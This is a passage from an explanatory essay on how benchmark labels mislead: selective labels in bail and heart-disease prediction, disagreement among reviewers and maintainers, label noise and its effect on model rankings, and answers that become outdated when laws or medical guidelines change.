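To evaluate such a model, Kleinberg and colleagues gave each jailed defendant the outcome of released defendants with similar files. On this basis, the model could reduce failures to appear by 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail 42.0 per cent fewer people without more failures to appear. The calculation assumes that judges would always follow the model and that they knew nothing relevant beyond the files. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of gang tattoos, which a judge can see but the data do not record. If judges jail every young defendant with such a tattoo, the outcomes of the released ones will make the jailed ones look safer than they are.

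They therefore tried a harsher assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. The model kept 58.3 per cent of its reduction in failures to appear and 44.2 per cent of its reduction in jailing, which leaves about 14 per cent fewer failures or 19 per cent fewer people in jail. These gains are still sizeable, but even this estimate assumes that the judges had comparable cases.

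Later work on the same data supports a more cautious claim about the judges. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied economist Ashesh Rambachan's framework for testing whether a judge's own preferences or unrecorded information could explain the decisions. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. This estimate does not show how well the other judges predict risk.

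*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for an exact estimate. Among people with the same recorded features, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of person must have some chance of release. If judges see information that is missing from the data, the study derives only a range. The second condition has an equivalent in lending, because a bank that refuses every applicant without a credit history has no repayment records from such applicants to extrapolate from.

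The range in the bail example is wide because it is calculated without assumptions about the 100 detained people. Its width equals their share of the 600, so the range is wider for models that disagree with judges more often. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges with a randomised trial in which only some officials receive advice from an AI system.

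Suppose a trial randomly assigns defendants to two large groups of equal size, and the model would release 600 in each. Judges without advice release 500 of their 600, of whom 75 fail to appear and 425 appear. Judges with advice release 450, of whom 10 fail to appear and 440 appear. Because the groups differ only by chance, if all 600 in either group were released, at least about 440 would appear and at least about 75 would not. The failure rate would therefore be between about 12.5 and 26.7 per cent. The group without advice would have given an upper limit of 29.2 per cent on its own. This modest improvement doesn't depend on guessing what the judges knew, but it does require that a defendant's behaviour depend only on whether the judge releases them, and not on how the judge reached the decision or what happened to other defendants.

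### Random release and expert audit

Releasing some defendants at random can also reveal some of the missing outcomes directly. If a court released 20 of the 100 detained defendants by lottery and 6 failed to appear, the best estimate for all 100 would be 30 failures. The model's failure rate would then be 105 out of 600, or 17.5 per cent. Because the sample is small, the plausible range would be about 14 to 22 per cent, which is still much narrower than the original range.

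A lottery needs no assumption about what judges can see. The objection is ethical, because judges would have to release people they believe should be in jail. A bank, by contrast, risks only its own money when it lends small sums to a few rejected applicants, and a hospital could offer a safe test to a random sample of patients it would normally send home.

Random selection also helps when the fact exists and someone only has to check it. In the method of *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), an auditor selects records at random with known probabilities, and an expert verifies them. If the expert is right, weighting each finding by the inverse of the record's selection probability gives an unbiased estimate of the corrected score. The audit stops once the margin of error is small enough. The method works when the expert can examine a photograph or a stored blood sample, but not when the outcome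 never happened, such as what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Experts can make informed guesses about outcomes that nobody observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose chance of neurological recovery could not be observed after a treatment decision. It scores a model on patients whose outcome is certain and, separately, against experts' estimates for the others. Keeping the scores separate is sensible because the experts may share the beliefs that led to the original treatment decisions, in which case agreement with them would be weak evidence about recovery.

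### When both faults occur together

The two faults can combine badly, as they did in a heart study. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The construct was acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The label was whether doctors went on to reopen or bypass an artery. This label is a proxy for the syndrome, and it exists only for patients who had an invasive test called catheterisation.

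Schubert and colleagues measured how often a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, where 0.5 is chance. The three models achieved between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterised patients. For patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the researchers checked the scores against major heart problems and deaths within 30 days. The results were between 0.381 and 0.478, which means the models tended to give lower scores to the patients who had these outcomes.

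Testing only some patients can reverse a ranking, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 50 have a disease that an ECG cannot show. Doctors test 40 of those 50 because of severe pain or worrying blood results, along with 20 of the 950 healthy patients. Of another 1,000 patients with abnormal ECGs, 300 are ill. Doctors test 280 of those 300 and 600 of the 700 healthy patients.

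| ECG | Ill among tested | Ill among untested |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 of 60 (67%) | 10 of 940 (1%) |
| Abnormal | 280 of 880 (32%) | 20 of 120 (17%) |

A model trained on tested patients correctly learns that a normal ECG means higher risk in that group. Among untested patients, a normal ECG means lower risk, but a benchmark made only from tested patients would not reveal the model's error there.

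In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues tried a standard remedy, giving more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones. The reversal still occurred when the weights were based only on data available to the model. Weights based on the true chance of testing prevented it, but calculating them requires the information that doctors had and the model lacked.

Changing the target worked better. A model trained to detect fully or nearly blocked arteries, which tend to show on an ECG, scored 0.709 among untested patients, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. The 30-day outcome is an imperfect proxy, since people have heart problems and die for reasons other than a missed diagnosis. Doctors may also have chosen not to give some very frail patients the invasive test, which could produce part of the reversal. Still, the proposed mechanism predicts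 the contrast between the two targets, and frailty alone would not obviously explain it.

### Checking one proxy against others

Guerdan and colleagues provide a way to work out which of these faults a task can have. Their causal diagram connects the facts a model sees, the facts only the human decision-maker sees, the decision, the construct and the proxy. Measurement error, which is the gap between proxy and construct, can affect any task. Four further sources of bias arise only if the decision affects the outcome:

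- intervention effects, where the decision changes the outcome itself
- selective labels, where the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome
- selection bias, where past decisions favoured some kinds of people over others
- confounding, where unrecorded facts influenced both the decision and the outcome

A model that counts jelly beans in a photograph escapes these four, while a bail model may face all of them.

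The framework also divides model building into measurement, where developers choose a proxy for the construct, and prediction, where they train a model on that proxy. Testing on unseen cases checks only the prediction. To examine the measurement, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. For the clinic with four patients, they would worry that the perfect model turns away Anna and Ben. Researchers seldom ask this question. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people who make decisions with the help of a model, and 66 treated the proxy as if it were the construct.

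When several proxies are available, developers can train a model on one and test it on the rest. In a bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, a model trained only to predict missed court hearings also reduced re-arrests by 11.1 per cent, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 per cent, with the same number of people in jail. This makes it less likely that the model reduced missed hearings while increasing crime.

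The check depends on the proxies having different faults. Both re-arrest figures reflect where the police look, and every outcome is missing for people whom judges jailed, so comparing the proxies cannot reveal either problem. Correcting only one fault may not be enough. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) finds that models remain considerably unreliable if developers correct for errors in the proxy but ignore the effects of treatment, or the reverse.

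## Verdicts an institution would not repeat

An official at a benefits agency may refuse a claim that a colleague would have approved under the same statute and guidance and with the same medical letters. The refusal is an unstable label, one that would differ if someone decided the case again. Rules can change between two decisions, but many verdicts would vary even if both decisions were made on the same day.

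Some of this variation comes from slips. An official who reads "May" as "March" on a doctor's letter will usually correct the decision after a second look. Officials also differ in lasting ways. One gives weight to a claimant's diary of symptoms, while a colleague always discounts it. In some files, a careful official who knows the rules could defend either answer.

A benchmark builder can partly separate these causes by having officials decide the same files again. Suppose officials contradict their own earlier decisions on 8 of 100 files, while two officials contradict each other on 20. The extra 12 contradictions probably reflect lasting differences between people. The builder can then show each official the other's reasoning. An official who made a mistake will tend to withdraw the decision. If both stand by their decisions but accept that the other's is defensible, the file probably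 allows both. Most agencies have only one recorded decision per file, so their records don't allow either test.

### One paper, two committees

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice tested how repeatable its verdicts are. In 2021 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) covers 882 of these papers. The committees gave opposite recommendations on 203 of them, or 23.0 per cent. If they had accepted the same share at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent.

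The disagreement is greater among accepted papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 per cent. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) found a similar rate in a smaller experiment at the 2014 conference. The right-hand column shows the counts implied by the 2021 experiment's rates.

| Recommendation | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
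| Committees split | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees reject | 101 | 580 |
| All papers | 166 | 882 |

Suppose a benchmark used one committee's 2021 recommendations as its labels. The other committee, whose members had read the papers, would score 77.0 per cent, slightly below the score of about 77.3 per cent for a program that always answered "reject". The verdicts do carry information, since a paper accepted by one committee had a 49 per cent chance of acceptance by the other, against 15 per cent for a paper the first had rejected. The accuracy score does not reflect this because more than three-quarters of the verdicts are rejections.

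Feedback from the conference's chairs suggests that some splits occurred because the paper was borderline, some because the committees disagreed about its merits, and some because one committee missed a flaw. A benchmark that stored only the first committee's verdict would treat all of these cases alike. Agreement does not prove that a verdict was right either, because both committees can miss the same flaw.

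### Code that maintainers had already merged

Maintainers play a similar gatekeeping role in software projects, deciding which changes to merge into the project's official code. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would merge code that had passed an automated benchmark.

The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with an automated grader that runs tests on each proposed fix. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, the oldest a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change, and asked them to review as they normally would, except that they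 should not require changes to include their own tests. In its main analysis, METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any change that failed the automated grader. In a check of 27 problems, it found only one where the grader had rejected valid work.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. Most of the rejected ones were apparently close, since the maintainers rated about 85 per cent of the human changes as at least 80 per cent of the way to mergeable. METR takes this as a sign that maintainers' subjective preferences affect whether a nearly ready change is accepted. That seems plausible, but each human change received only one new review, so the study cannot distinguish reviewing mistakes from differences between maintainers or shifts in standards since the original merge.

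To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. A model whose changes were accepted 34 per cent of the time would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Maintainers rejected changes for reasons including poor style, breaking other parts of the project, and failing to fix the reported problem.

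Maintainers' verdicts also improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores from one model to the next, but this result is weak. The difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when counting only models that were the best available at their release.

METR cautions that the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, that the problems were old, and that some reviewers may have recognised human code already in their project. The models also had one attempt each, whereas human contributors normally revise a change after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might resolve many of the complaints. Newer models might also do better. The study is still good evidence that the test pass rate overstated how often these models' first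 attempts were ready to merge.

### Dividing by 68 per cent

The adjusted score means that maintainers accepted the hypothetical model's work half as often as they accepted human work that had been merged before. Concluding that half of the model's work was acceptable would require further assumptions about the maintainers' mistakes.

Let $g$ be the share of a model's changes that are acceptable. Maintainers accept an acceptable change with probability $s$ and an unacceptable one with probability $f$. If they review everything, the acceptance rate $r$ and the share $g$ are related by

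$$r = gs + (1-g)f \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

With $r = 0.34$, $s = 0.68$ and $f = 0$, the share is 50 per cent. If maintainers also accept a tenth of the unacceptable changes, the share falls to $0.24/0.58$, or about 41 per cent. METR's division is correct only if maintainers never accept unacceptable changes, and it is hard to believe that reviewers who reject a third of previously merged code never make the opposite mistake.

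METR's design reduces this problem because, for the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the tests, so false acceptances could come only from those changes. If 70 per cent of the model's changes had passed, the share of acceptable work would be $(0.34 - 0.7 \times 0.1)/0.58$, or about 47 per cent.

The 68 per cent baseline is uncertain. With 47 changes, its standard error is almost 7 points, so sampling error alone could put it between about 55 and 81 per cent. Dividing 34 per cent by those figures gives adjusted scores between 42 and 62 per cent. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that all 47 human changes deserved to be merged. If some got through by luck the first time, maintainers accept good work more than 68 per cent of the time, and the models' adjusted scores are too high. If maintainers recognised some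 of the human code, that would inflate the baseline and make the adjusted scores too low.

### What random errors do to a score

Unstable verdicts matter differently when someone uses them as labels to compare systems. Take a task with two possible answers, such as "award" and "refuse", and suppose for now that each case has one right answer. The label is wrong with probability $e$, whether or not the system is right. A system with true accuracy $a$ matches the label in two ways: both are right, with probability $a(1-e)$, or both are wrong, with probability $(1-a)e$. Its observed accuracy is

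$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a system that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 82 per cent, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 74 per cent. The better system still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 8. A perfect system would score 90 per cent. If half the labels are wrong, every system scores 50 per cent and the benchmark cannot distinguish them.

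A smaller gap is harder to detect because the sampling noise doesn't shrink with it. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, a benchmark needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many cases to separate two closely matched systems as reliably as it would with correct labels. With 10 per cent label errors, that is roughly 1.6 times as many.

One can estimate $e$ from repeated decisions. If two decisions on the same case are independently wrong with probability $e$, they differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. The 23 per cent disagreement at NeurIPS would correspond to an error rate of about 13 per cent if every paper were equally uncertain. The disagreement would be the same if decisions were coin tosses on 46 per cent of the papers and always agreed on the rest, but the accuracy ceiling would be 77 per cent instead of about 87.

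### Errors that a system shares

The formula fails if a system tends to make the same mistakes as the institution. Let $c$ be the share of the wrongly labelled cases on which the system gives the same wrong answer. It gains credit on those cases and loses it on the other wrongly labelled ones, so its observed accuracy is

$$a + e(2c-1)$$

A benchmark might contain 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly labelled. System A is right on 900 claims, and its mistakes are independent of the agency's, so it scores 82 per cent as before. System B is right on only 800, but it learned from the agency's past decisions and repeats all 100 of the agency's mistakes, so it scores 90 per cent. B would tie with A if it repeated 60 of those mistakes, and would beat A if it repeated more.

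Collecting more claims would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A second official from the same agency will usually correct the 100 wrong labels if they are slips, but will confirm them if they come from a habit that the whole office shares.

### Why rankings often survive

Rankings have changed surprisingly little when the pictures and labels changed. In one comparison of the original ImageNet with the rebuilt version from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), none of the 13 leading models moved by more than one place. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, describe another re-creation, made from web pictures chosen by their captions. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on it.

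Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran a more extreme test in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures in each of 1,000 entirely different classes. A program assigned pictures to classes by comparing their web captions with dictionary definitions, and no human checked the labels, so they were much noisier than ImageNet's. They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new pictures, limiting their tuning to avoid steering the results towards the expected order. The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order as they had on ImageNet.

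The scores were far lower than on ImageNet. The oldest design, AlexNet, got about 40 per cent instead of 57, and the best one got about 60 instead of 85. Yet the best was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Random label errors could produce this pattern. With 1,000 classes, a wrong answer almost never matches a wrong label, so observed accuracy is roughly $a(1-e)$, where $a$ is the true accuracy and $e$ is the share of labels that are wrong. The ratio between two designs' scores therefore stays the same. An error rate of 29 per cent would turn 85 and 57 per cent into about 60 and 40. This doesn't establish that 29 per cent of the labels are wrong, because the pictures also vary more and the designs had years of tuning for ImageNet, both of which could lower the scores too.

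ImageNot supports using noisy labels to track progress between quite different designs. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending the result to other uses, such as measuring what a model can do. Models with similar scores are also harder to rank. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models with new, more careful labels. The old and new scores were closely correlated among the weaker half of the models but less so among the stronger ones, some of which already matched the new labels better than ImageNet's original labels did. When models are more accurate than the labels, a further gain on the old score may come from learning the labels' quirks.

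### One label for each case

To find the better of two systems on a binary classification task, it is better to label more cases once than to collect several labels for each case and take the majority, which is the usual response to unreliable labels. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Don't Label Twice* for large enough labeling budgets.

Suppose each labeller is right 80 per cent of the time. With single labels, the expected gap between two systems is 60 per cent of its true size. The majority of three labellers is right 89.6 per cent of the time, which raises the expected gap to about 79 per cent of its true size, or 1.32 times the gap with single labels. But the same money would buy single labels for three times as many cases, which cuts the sampling error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. Using the majority of three labellers can never widen the gap by a factor of more than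 1.5, whatever their accuracy, so the gain is always smaller than $\sqrt{3}$. The full proof covers any odd number of labels per case. It applies only to large budgets, but a numerical search over more than four billion settings gave the same result for smaller ones.

The theorem allows for some connection between the systems' mistakes and the labellers'. Only cases where the two systems give different answers affect their ranking, since a label on any other case helps or hurts both equally. The main condition is that labels are at least as accurate on the cases only the better system gets right as on those only the worse one gets right. The benefit example violates this condition badly, because the agency mislabelled half of the 180 claims that only A gets right and none of the 80 that only B gets right. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent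 Systems, overstates this work by summarising it as proof that noisy labels are not a problem for reliable benchmarking.

ImageNot's nine designs also learned from noisy labels, and their ranking still held. Shared mistakes change a ranking only if some systems share them much more than others do. This risk is greater when one system has trained on an agency's old decisions and another has learned the statute.

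Dorner and Hardt say several labels per case can also be worthwhile if new cases are expensive to obtain or if exact accuracy matters more than the ranking. They advise builders to collect several labels on a small sample first, to find out where instructions are ambiguous and whether the labellers are biased. An agency with thousands of old decisions can get single labels for almost nothing, but it would have to pay for repeat decisions on a sample.

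### When more than one answer is reasonable

Dorner and Hardt define the right answer as the answer most labellers in the whole population would give. If 60 per cent of officials would award a claim, "award" is right and the other 40 per cent are making errors. That description is reasonable if the minority has slipped, but less convincing if it has read the file carefully and applied the rules in a way that the majority accepts as legitimate.

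In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objects to treating all variation in human labels as noise, because that assumes every case has a single ground truth. She uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences between labels, as opposed to annotation errors. In a talk, she says she avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues also criticise evaluations of language and vision systems for relying on a single ground truth.

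The number of people who chose each answer does not fully describe this variation, because raters usually have to pick one option even if they think two are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that stand in for human raters, for instance to decide whether a text is toxic. Its final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a rater could consider several ratings correct. Instead of making a forced choice, raters can give a response set by marking every option that seems reasonable.

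Two offices whose officials hold the same views about a claim can record different award rates solely because the officials who would accept either verdict choose differently. In a hypothetical example, 50 per cent of officials in each office think that only an award is defensible, 20 per cent think that only a refusal is, and 30 per cent would accept either. If the undecided officials in one office award a third of the time, its recorded award rate is 60 per cent. If those in the other give claimants the benefit of the doubt, its rate is 80 per cent.

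Guerdan and colleagues express this as a chain of two steps. Let $\theta^*$ list the shares of raters who would hold each response set after careful thought. A matrix $E$ describes how lapses of attention change those sets, and a matrix $F$ describes how people choose one option from a set. The distribution of recorded choices is then

$$O = F(E\theta^*)$$

Many combinations of views, lapses and tie-breaking habits produce the same $O$, so forced choices alone are not enough to identify the combination. The model is also simpler than a real office because it assumes that all raters lapse and break ties in the same way.

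Tie-breaking can lead evaluators to choose the wrong model as a judge. If people who find a comment borderline tend to answer "not toxic", while a model with the same view of the comment tends to answer "toxic", a forced choice counts them as disagreeing. Another model might match the recorded answers more often but judge the clear cases less well. The first version of the paper reports that, when five commercial models rated online comments for toxicity, the usual method picked a judge that performed 34 per cent worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for indeterminacy. Existing collections mostly contain forced choices, though, so researchers have to estimate the response sets or collect new ratings.

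Ratings are also unstable when a model replaces the human raters. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, find that language models used as judges give inconsistent ratings when they rate the same material more than once.

### One right answer or several

Dorner and Hardt agree that several labels help in understanding a task, and they recommend that builders publish all the labels they collect, privacy permitting, so that others can combine them differently. Plank does not deny that some labels are mistakes. The two sides disagree about how to treat cases on which careful people still differ. For their purposes, Dorner and Hardt treat the majority answer as correct and minority labels as errors that will average out over many cases. Plank and Guerdan and colleagues think the variation can be part of the correct description of a case, so averaging it away removes something the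 benchmark should measure.

Which system ranks higher can depend on whether a benchmark tests for the majority verdict or for the range of acceptable verdicts. On claims where officials accept both outcomes but 60 per cent choose an award, a system that always answers "award" is better at predicting the majority, while one that answers "either is defensible" is better at recognising discretion. Labelling another million claims once each would not settle which should rank higher, because the dispute is about what the benchmark should measure.

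A benchmark with only one official's decision per claim can still capture some of the variation between officials if it uses the Brier score, which rewards a system for accurately stating how often officials would award the claim. This keeps most of the labour saved by labelling each claim once. But a stated probability of 60 per cent does not show whether the other 40 per cent of officials made a mistake, follow a stricter habit or made a defensible choice, and a claimant would want to know this when deciding whether to ask for a review.

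## Answers that change with the rules or in response to predictions

If a benefits agency raises its savings limit from \$6,000 to \$10,000, a claimant with \$8,000 would go from ineligible to eligible on the same facts. A prediction can also change the answer. If a school hears that a pupil is likely to drop out and finds her a tutor, she may graduate because of the warning. Neither change involves a mistake or a disagreement, so more careful labelling would not prevent it.

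### A new rule or a new caseload

Let $P_t(x)$ be the share of claims at time $t$ that have the file $x$, and $P_t(y \mid x)$ the probability that the agency gives such a claim the answer $y$. The two together describe the agency's work:

$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x)$$

The new savings limit changes the second factor. A recession that brings in more claims for back pain changes only the first.

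A change in the caseload and a change in the rules can both lower a system's accuracy, but they need different corrections. Suppose a system matches the agency on 95 per cent of claims about fractures and 75 per cent of claims about back pain. If back pain goes from a fifth of the caseload to half of it, accuracy falls from 91 to 85 per cent. The old labels are still right, so the builder can reweight the old results to fit the new caseload. If instead the savings limit rises, and 100 of 1,000 benchmark claims come from people with savings between the old and new limits, reweighting won't help because those 100 claims need new labels. A real reform often changes both the rules and the caseload, because people with \$8,000 in savings who never bothered to apply before will start to.

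### Examples from law, medicine and content rules

In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court rejected a woman's claim to her late sister's old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The insured sister had left no spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary, but the statute did not include siblings among the eligible heirs. A 2015 amendment added siblings for cases in which no closer heir exists. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) uses the case to show how a model that relies on the current text gets the 2014 question wrong.

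Medical guidelines also change, for example when new drugs arrive. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites a Korean medical society's obesity guidelines, which recommended different treatments in 2018 and 2024. Whether an old label is still correct after such a change depends on the question. The answer to "What did the 2018 guideline recommend?" stays the same, but the answer to "Which treatment works best?" may change. It may change because a better drug now exists, in which case the old label was correct when it was written, or because new trials showed that the label was wrong from the start.

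Labels such as "harmful" depend even more on the rule. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies five safety policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The share labelled unsafe rises from zero under the most permissive policy to 59 per cent under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a couple embracing. Developers also disagree with one another in practice. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which presents a model that screens images, applies its own policy to an existing dataset and relabels some pictures marked "sexual" or "violence" as not violating that policy.

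### How many answers are out of date

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five popular sets of factual questions against the web in July 2025. Among questions whose answers can change over time, between 24 per cent (in Natural Questions) and 64 per cent (in BoolQ) had an outdated answer. One recorded answer still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. The shares of all questions are lower. The reported percentages are probably too high, because in a manual check only about 90 per cent of the retrieved answers matched the evidence behind them, and a wrongly retrieved answer usually makes the recorded one look outdated.

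Estimates of how often answers change in law and medicine vary with how researchers choose the questions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the law cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the text in force in September 2026. In 50.7 per cent of the decisions, at least one cited provision had since changed. But in their earlier benchmark, which used the statutes of 2024, only 2.3 per cent of citations were outdated two years later. In medicine, *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) drew 16,501 questions from systematic reviews and found 512, or about 3 per cent, on which the medical consensus had changed.

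Amending a law does not always change the answer to a legal question. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested this with 13 open-weight models on questions from Thai decisions. Each model answered each question once with the text in force on the day of the decision and once with the current text. Language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 by the rules of the Thai bar examination. Scores were 0.45 points lower on average with the current text on the 428 questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule. They were no lower on the 331 questions where it had changed only the wording. Scores were 0.79 points lower when the cited provision no longer existed.

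The size of an edit did not reliably predict the damage. One amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with a reference to one of them, which removed a buyer's protection. The models usually still cited the right section numbers after such changes, so a scorer that checked only the numbers would have missed most of the problem. A scorer that checked only verdicts would also have missed most of it, because the right text raised agreement with the court by just 1.6 percentage points across all the amended provisions, and most of the gain was in the reasoning.

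### How a frozen benchmark can favour the worse system

Suppose the new savings limit reverses the right answer for 10 per cent of the benchmark's claims. System A applies the old limit and is right by the old rules 95 per cent of the time. System B applies the new limit and is right by the new rules 98 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are spread evenly across the claims, A scores 95 per cent on the frozen labels and B scores 88.4 per cent. On the new labels, A scores 86 per cent and B scores 98 per cent. An agency that chose by the frozen score would buy A, which applies the outdated limit.

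An outdated answer key can reverse the ranking of two models. Guan and colleagues tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions, each offering the current recommendation, a superseded one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 per cent of the time and the superseded one 15 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, chose them 54 and 27 per cent of the time. An answer key based on the older guidelines would therefore have put the smaller model ahead, by 27 per cent to 15. The example is extreme because the answer to every question had changed and the questions named the newer guideline. An ordinary medical benchmark would contain only a few such questions, but they might still be enough to reorder models with similar scores.

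Jiang and colleagues measured how often models gave an up-to-date answer that the benchmark marked wrong. On the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini did so on 24 per cent of questions and the older Llama-2-7B on 10 per cent. They infer that outdated labels lower newer models' scores more. That is plausible, but the two models with the highest rates overall, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, were also part of the system that searched the web for the current answers, so some of these models' agreement with those answers may come from tendencies they share with that system.

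### Dating the question

The simplest fix is to put a date in the question, as in "Was this claimant entitled to the benefit on 1 June 2014?" The right answer then stays the same when the rules change. But the question now also tests knowledge of old rules, which models often lack. When Guan and colleagues asked about earlier guidelines by year, models' accuracy was only 25 to 54 per cent of their accuracy on current guidelines.

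A court generally applies the law in force when the relevant events happened, which may differ from the law on the day it decides. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a Chinese dispute decided in 2023 over a guarantee from 2016, before the Civil Code took effect in 2021. They built TALD-Bench from 51,956 judgments issued between 2022 and 2024, half of which applied the older statutes. A model gets credit for a provision only if it also picks the right version. All nine models tested scored above 70 per cent on cases under the new code and below 25 per cent on cases under the old law, mostly because they applied the new code to old events.

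These scores understate the models' knowledge of the law. When asked directly, the models distinguished old provisions from new ones 88 to 100 per cent of the time. A hint about how the law applies over time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from around 14 per cent to around 50 per cent. A low score on dated questions can therefore result from a failure to check which law applies, as well as from a lack of knowledge of the old law.

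In other studies, models made the opposite mistake. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models without search tools on statutes amended after their training, and the models confidently applied the superseded text. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), three chatbots answered 50 to 70 per cent of questions about a 2018 reform of Indian contract remedies correctly, and 80 to 100 per cent of those on settled doctrine, though only ten questions covered the reform. Models may favour whichever version of the law appears most in their training data. This habit could look like legal skill on a benchmark that covers only the old law or only the new law.

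### Keeping several versions of the labels

Builders can also keep the cases and add a new set of labels whenever the rule changes. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform does this. Specialists label a fixed collection of content under the old policy and relabel it under the new one, and each label stays tied to one version of the policy. Comparing the two sets of labels shows which content the new policy treats differently. Pinterest then scores its human reviewers and models against the new labels only.

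The dataset in *Case as Judge* (2026) contains 50,000 social media notes, and a change of policy alters the labels of 10,000 of them. A system that followed the new policy perfectly would match only 80 per cent of the old labels.

Reviewers would contradict some of their own decisions even if the policy stayed the same, so Pinterest's comparison would be more informative if the specialists also relabelled a sample under the old policy.

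Relabelling requires someone with the authority to decide again. A platform can ask its own policy staff, but nobody can ask the Thai Supreme Court how it would have decided the sister's claim under the 2015 text. A builder would need lawyers' opinions, which are evidence of the answer but not a ruling. A builder can, however, easily record the version of the law behind each decision. Akarajaradwong and colleagues looked at 53 legal benchmarks and found that only nine clearly do so. They add that none grades models on the version, but TALD-Bench, which is on their list, does.

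### Supplying the rule

A benchmark builder can instead supply the current rule with each case, as policy-based benchmarks do. This suits an agency that already plans to give the system its current guidance.

Models do not always follow the rule they are given. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations, such as new dose limits and narrower groups of eligible patients. They gave models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0 per cent of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9 per cent. Full incorporation is a strict standard, and 91.6 per cent of the model's answers were clinically correct. Two clinicians also checked a sample of a weaker model's answers,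 and 61 of the 144 incomplete ones were clinically wrong. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) similarly reports that models often recognise risky content in images but do not reliably follow a changed policy about it.

A test is harder when the system has to search for the rule than when it is given it. For the 13 models in the Thai experiment, a search tool restricted to the law in force at the time recovered 0.11 of the 0.25 points lost on amended provisions and 0.47 of the 0.79 points lost on repealed ones. Scores on such a test depend on the search tool as well as on the model's reasoning.

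### Splitting the data by date

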